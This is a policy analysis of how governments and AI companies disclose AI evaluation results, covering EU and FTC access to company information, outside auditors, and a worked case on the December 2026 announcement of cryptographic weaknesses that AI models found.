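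The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 mixed the two approaches. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated attack and GLM-5.2 completed 11, while the "leading U.S. models" averaged 28.5. The comparison names both Chinese models but reports the more capable American ones as a group. Naming the Chinese models makes sense for safety, because anyone can download them and run them without safeguards, but readers could easily come away more worried about the less capable models.

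British practice is some evidence against the fear among defenders of secrecy that publishing results makes companies refuse access. The comparison is imperfect because Britain has fewer leading AI developers to protect and, according to the Associated Press, AISI has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) regards technical credibility as the British institute's main strength, which would be hard to maintain if outsiders couldn't read its work.

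The EU has taken a more formal approach. Companies that sign the code of practice give the European Commission's AI Office fuller reports. For companies that don't sign, the AI Act lets the office demand documents and test models itself. Since August 2026, companies that refuse have risked fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This arrangement lets the Office check, on the public's behalf, whether a company's published summary omits an alarming result from the full report. But the Act also requires the Office to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so the public may never learn what it finds. Any EU resident can request documents that the Commission holds, including ones from companies. The Commission can refuse to protect commercial interests, unless there is an "overriding public interest" in disclosure. That test at least requires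 officials to consider the benefits of publication, which the American foreseeable harm standard doesn't.

The Office could help without releasing any company's report. Each year it could publish how many summaries it had compared with full reports, how many it had asked companies to correct, and whether the companies had done so.

### Making companies hand over information

Government secrecy does less damage when other public bodies can get the same facts from companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer protection agency, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Companies can challenge such demands, but the FTC can ask a court to enforce them.

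The FTC's power comes from laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, so it works best when a company's own records contradict what it told customers. For example, the company may have claimed that a safeguard worked after staff had seen it fail. Those laws are harder to apply to a danger the company never mentioned.

Compelling a company to disclose information to the FTC doesn't make it public. Federal law exempts material obtained this way from FOIA requests and limits what the agency can reveal about trade secrets. The public may learn the findings later from a lawsuit, settlement or report. In January 2024, for example, the FTC ordered five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to provide information about partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, and its staff published a report a year later. A year is reasonable for an industry study but would be far too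 slow for incident guidance.

Outside auditors may soon see more than the FTC does. In a voluntary accord signed with the White House in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire such auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may sign contracts before anyone knows exactly what the auditors should check. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance.

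Unless the standards settle the matter, each contract will determine what an auditor may read and publish. Financial auditing is one model. The auditor sees confidential accounts and keeps its working papers private, but a public company's shareholders get the auditor's signed opinion. An AI auditor could similarly publish a short statement listing the kinds of records it saw, any it asked for and didn't get, and whether the company's public safety reports left out anything that would change their conclusions.

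Like an outside evaluator, the auditor would depend on the company for its next contract. Requiring the company to publish its reasons for replacing an auditor would help a little, and so would letting the auditor report a serious danger to a regulator without the company's permission. The accord is voluntary, but the FTC could bring a deception case against a company that advertised an independent audit while hiding records from the auditor.

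## A case worked through: the encryption weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps online messages private and lets a browser check that it has reached the right website. In late 2026, the two companies and the American government had to decide how much to tell the public about this danger to almost everyone who uses the internet. The public learned that the weaknesses existed, but not how they worked or which algorithms had them.

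### What happened

Anthropic and OpenAI haven't given exact dates for their discoveries, but their joint statement places them "in recent months" (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. According to two unnamed sources cited by Reuters, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had also paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of the sources said Anthropic's had been on hold since October (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026).

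On 2 December the government published two notices, described in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). In one, the NSA and two other agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In the other, the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, algorithms designed to withstand a future quantum computer. In its guidance, the NSA told them to remove several older methods but didn't say that any of these had a new weakness.

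Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. The companies published their joint statement on 5 December.

| Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use | Which algorithms have them |
| The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed | How the attacks work, and how much computing they would take |
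| The new post-quantum standards don't share them | Exactly when the companies found them |
| They are not an immediate threat to the public | |
| Everyone should move to the new standards sooner | |

More details came out within days. Soghoian (2026), in *The Internet Needs New Locks. Don't Let NSA Pick Them*, reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has said the most common 256-bit elliptic curve is weaker than people thought. An elliptic curve is the mathematical basis of one widely used kind of encryption. Google has announced that from 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser will stop trusting website certificates that use that curve. As of 9 December, according to Soghoian, no US agency had named a vulnerable algorithm.

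### The attacks Anthropic published

Anthropic had published other attacks on cryptography that year. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) discusses two papers from July, both produced with the company's Claude Mythos model. One attacked HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents that nobody had yet adopted. The attack roughly halved HAWK's "bits" of security. A method with 128 bits should take about 2^128 steps to break, and halving the bits reduces that to about 2^64, which is far fewer. Doubling the key size would restore the protection but make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction.

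The other paper improved an attack on AES, a standard cipher that scrambles data in repeated rounds. The attack worked only on a version with fewer rounds than the one people use. Cryptographers routinely study such weakened versions to see how much safety margin the full cipher has.

On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. The company had first shown the results to the government and to a panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. It said the attack had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in this kind of mathematics.

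| Finding | Do people rely on the target? | Could an attacker use it now? | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | No | Only against a weakened practice version | July |
| AES with fewer rounds | Only on the full version | No | July |
| Lattices | Yes, increasingly | No | November, after outside review |
| The undisclosed weaknesses | Yes | Not immediately, according to the companies and the agencies | No |

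Publishing the HAWK attack was easy to justify, because it gave criminals nothing to break into and warned standards bodies before anyone relied on the method. The lattice paper is a closer comparison, since it concerned algorithms that governments were telling everyone to adopt. The important difference seems to be that the lattice attack needs a quantum computer much better than any that exists, whereas some of the undisclosed attacks may need only more computing power or further improvement. That is an inference, because the companies haven't said how much work their attacks would take.

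Publication also let other people check the lattice result. Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that outside cryptographers judged it interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. Only the few people with access can check the undisclosed weaknesses, so the public has to take "not an immediate threat" on trust.

### Who could misuse the details

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and said it would remain "the domain of national security" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). This suggests that the main threat is foreign governments. They have the money for large computers, and some have been recording encrypted traffic, hoping to read it later.

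Even if the attacks aren't practical yet, publishing them could do harm, because a government could use a published method as a starting point and spend years improving it. The harm test therefore still favours keeping the method secret for a while. The marginal harm of publishing depends on how soon such a government would find the weakness itself. One of the Reuters sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If the companies made their discoveries in October and a rival needed another 90 days, it could catch up in January. Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards until the first half of 2027.

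This calculation is very rough. A rival with an equally good model would still have to direct it to the right problem, and might fail. But the December notices made that search easier by revealing that there was something to find, which makes them an idea hazard in Bostrom's terms.

The NSA's guidance was a further hint. On the day it appeared, Valsorda (2026), who maintains cryptographic software, compared the methods it accepted with those it rejected and inferred which family of algorithms was probably affected. Valsorda explained this in a hurried post, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. A foreign intelligence agency could presumably make the same comparison, but the owner of a small business probably couldn't. Leaving out the name was therefore most effective at keeping it from the readers least able to misuse it.

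### Could defenders act without the details?

Engineers can mostly protect systems without knowing how the attack works, because nobody can patch a weakness in mathematics and the remedy is to replace the algorithm. Many people don't have to do anything. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that automatic updates will bring the improvement to users of reputable services and devices.

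An organisation with hundreds of old systems needs more help, because it has to decide which to replace first. If it knew which algorithm was affected, it could start with the systems that use it. The guidance helped somewhat by suggesting larger versions of some established algorithms as a stopgap, but the NSA wrote it mainly for classified and military networks, and experts had to explain it to everyone else.

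An invented example shows how much knowing the name might help. Suppose a hospital sends records that must stay private for 20 years, and an attacker stores all of them. Without the name, the hospital takes four years to switch to safe encryption, and the attack becomes practical in year five. The attacker can then read today's records for 15 of their 20 private years, and those sent just before the switch for 19. The average is 17 years, so the four years of records add up to 4 × 17 = 68 units of exposure, where one unit is one year's records being readable for one year.

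Suppose that naming the algorithm lets the hospital switch in three years but also brings the attack forward to year four. The exposure falls to 3 × 17.5 = 52.5. Naming the algorithm would reduce exposure if it sped up the switch by more than about two and a half months. The result would be different for data that only has to stay secret for a day, which would be useless by the time the attack worked.

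The same calculation favours withholding the *method*. Publishing it would also bring the attack forward, perhaps by more, but would hardly speed up the switch.

### Who heard first, and who chose the words

The US government learned of the discovery first. Whitehouse said the NCSC heard about it from its American partner through classified channels, but didn't say when. Eight technology companies, including Google and Cloudflare, endorsed the American guidance on the day it appeared. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had received a briefing. As with Anthropic's Glasswing programme, an early warning to such companies also protects their many users.

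It is less clear who decided what the public would hear. The companies describe a consultation but don't say who made the final decision. When journalists asked why the details weren't public, Whitehouse said that question was "for NSA". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide that it should determine "who sees what when". These statements suggest that the NSA had the most influence, but they don't show that the companies wanted to publish more.

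The NSA is an awkward choice for that decision, because it would like to read foreign messages protected by the same algorithms. Soghoian says it has a long history of keeping quiet about weaknesses and planting its own, and asks whether it already knew about the ones disclosed in December. Only people with access to classified information could answer that. In the NSA's favour, it told everyone to replace the old cryptography. An agency mainly interested in exploiting the weaknesses would have had good reason to say nothing, since foreign governments can follow the advice too.

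Outsiders had almost no way to contest the wording. The companies' statement gives no date for releasing more, names no independent reviewer and provides no way to appeal. An agency would probably refuse a freedom-of-information request under the exemption for classified information, and would take months to answer in any case. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret and would risk losing access if they spoke.

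The companies could at least object publicly, and did so politely. In a statement, they pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Reuters treated the statement as a hint of tension with the government.

### What the vagueness cost

The official wording was hard to reconcile. The NSA wanted its own audience to accelerate immediately, but that day it also signed a joint notice saying there was no immediate and widespread threat. The two positions can be consistent if the replacement takes years and attackers are already storing data. The notice's wording also allows for a threat that is immediate but narrow. The companies dropped "widespread" and said there was no immediate threat "to the public". Whitehouse said there was no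 immediate threat at all.

The dates differed as well. The two companies aimed to move their own systems by mid-2027, while Britain kept its target of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. A presidential order from June had given American agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. These dates applied to different organisations, but a hospital manager deciding how worried to be would have found them confusing.

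In the 6 December CyberScoop report *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) calls the disclosure "messy and confusing". People online guessed at the missing details, and some claimed that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Many also confused the secret discoveries with the lattice paper, which Anthropic had published two days before the government's notices. Johnson takes the companies' statement to suggest that their technology isn't close to completely breaking any modern cryptography. That may be right, but the companies promised only that there was no immediate threat to the public.

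Well-informed people added to the confusion. Shostack (2026) recounts in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that Prince told people not to ignore the news, then retreated to advising them to follow the NSA's guidelines. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the notices. The security expert Bruce Schneier passed on a reliable source's claim that a specific algorithm was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. They may call an algorithm broken when an attack takes fewer steps than the algorithm's designers intended, even if the attack would still take centuries.

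The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the notices. A precise announcement of a real weakness might also have caused a fall, so we can't blame all of it on the notices' vagueness. But because they were vague, investors had only rumours to help them judge whether their holdings were at risk.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets America's civilian cryptography standards, was the body best placed to calm people. NIST (2026) posted one short statement late on 3 December. In it, NIST expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and told organisations to speed up their plans, but named no algorithms. It based that confidence on "the recent research results reported by Anthropic", which Soghoian takes to mean the lattice paper. If so, NIST said nothing about how serious the secret discoveries were. Soghoian also found no link to the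 statement on NIST's home page or news pages.

Soghoian worries more about a rushed worldwide replacement of encryption, without the years of planning that preceded the year 2000 computer bug. Hurried changes to important networks can take them offline. No one has yet counted such failures, so this harm is a forecast.

### The defence of withholding

The companies' best argument is that they gave defenders the advice they needed and withheld information that would mainly help attackers. They say they test their models' code-breaking abilities before release because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and strengthened the safeguards meant to stop those models from helping develop new attacks.

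Supporters can add that a fixed disclosure deadline suits this case badly. Ninety days is often enough to patch a program but far too little to replace the encryption in cars, bank cards and power stations. Publication also couldn't be undone. Altman argues that the government has an unusually strong interest in code-breaking, and that a private company shouldn't settle a question of national security by itself.

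These are good reasons to withhold the method, but much weaker reasons to withhold the dates of discovery. A rival might learn a little about the companies' progress from the dates, but the public would learn how long it had waited for a warning. The companies could reduce suspicion by giving the dates to an independent reviewer, or by publishing a hash of each finding so that nobody could later alter it undetected.

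### The critics' case

Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, and NIST, rather than the NSA, to speak for the government. Cryptographers trust an algorithm because many people have tried and failed to break it. When the NSA says which replacements are safe but won't explain what went wrong with the old ones, outsiders can't fully check its advice. Soghoian thinks that some of the NSA's choices are fast but not the safest available, and that companies should prefer the options independent cryptographers trust most.

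Critics also object to restrictions on research. According to the Reuters sources, the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and a "first look" at significant findings. One source said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. The other said the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work, so that they could no longer read it. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on 8 December the agency disputed accounts of the pause, so its exact role remains unclear.

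Anthropic has since barred customers, including vetted security professionals, from using its models to develop new code-breaking methods. Soghoian, who told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," expects researchers to switch to downloadable models, many of them Chinese. Those who use the Chinese companies' online services could end up helping to train the models that worry Washington.

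This is a strong argument against stopping research, but it doesn't show that the companies should have published their methods. They could keep an attack secret while continuing to look for others, and their statement suggests they favor doing so. If the argument is right, the secret may not last long, which is a reason to set a review date.

On the evidence so far, withholding the method looks justified, but withholding the name of the affected algorithm looks doubtful. The guidance gave experts enough to make a good guess at which one it was, while the people who most needed a plain answer had to wait for browser makers. The US agencies could have named the algorithm in the first notice, said what it protects and promised an independent assessment. The panel that reviewed the lattice paper would have been an obvious choice to carry it out.

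### What would show whether withholding was right

The most useful evidence would be the date when somebody else finds the same weakness. The secrecy gained very little time if an independent team publishes the weakness within a few months, but a good deal if capable teams search for two years and fail. It would also matter whether whoever finds it relied on hints in the December notices.

The full papers, once published, should show how much computing power the attacks need. If even the largest government couldn't have carried them out, the agencies could safely have named the algorithm at once. If a government could have carried them out within months, "no immediate threat" was too reassuring.

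Researchers could test whether naming the curve mattered by scanning public websites for the algorithms they use and tracking how quickly organisations changed their encryption. Suppose 2% of the affected sites switched each week after the government's notices, and 6% each week after Mozilla named the curve. That would suggest that naming it earlier would have protected people sooner, though Chrome's deadline could explain part of the increase.

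Evidence about attacks would be harder to interpret. A government that could read other people's messages would try to hide that ability, so a lack of known victims wouldn't prove that withholding had worked. A confirmed attack from before December would show that the attacker already had a method, and that withholding had mainly kept the victims from learning which encryption to replace.
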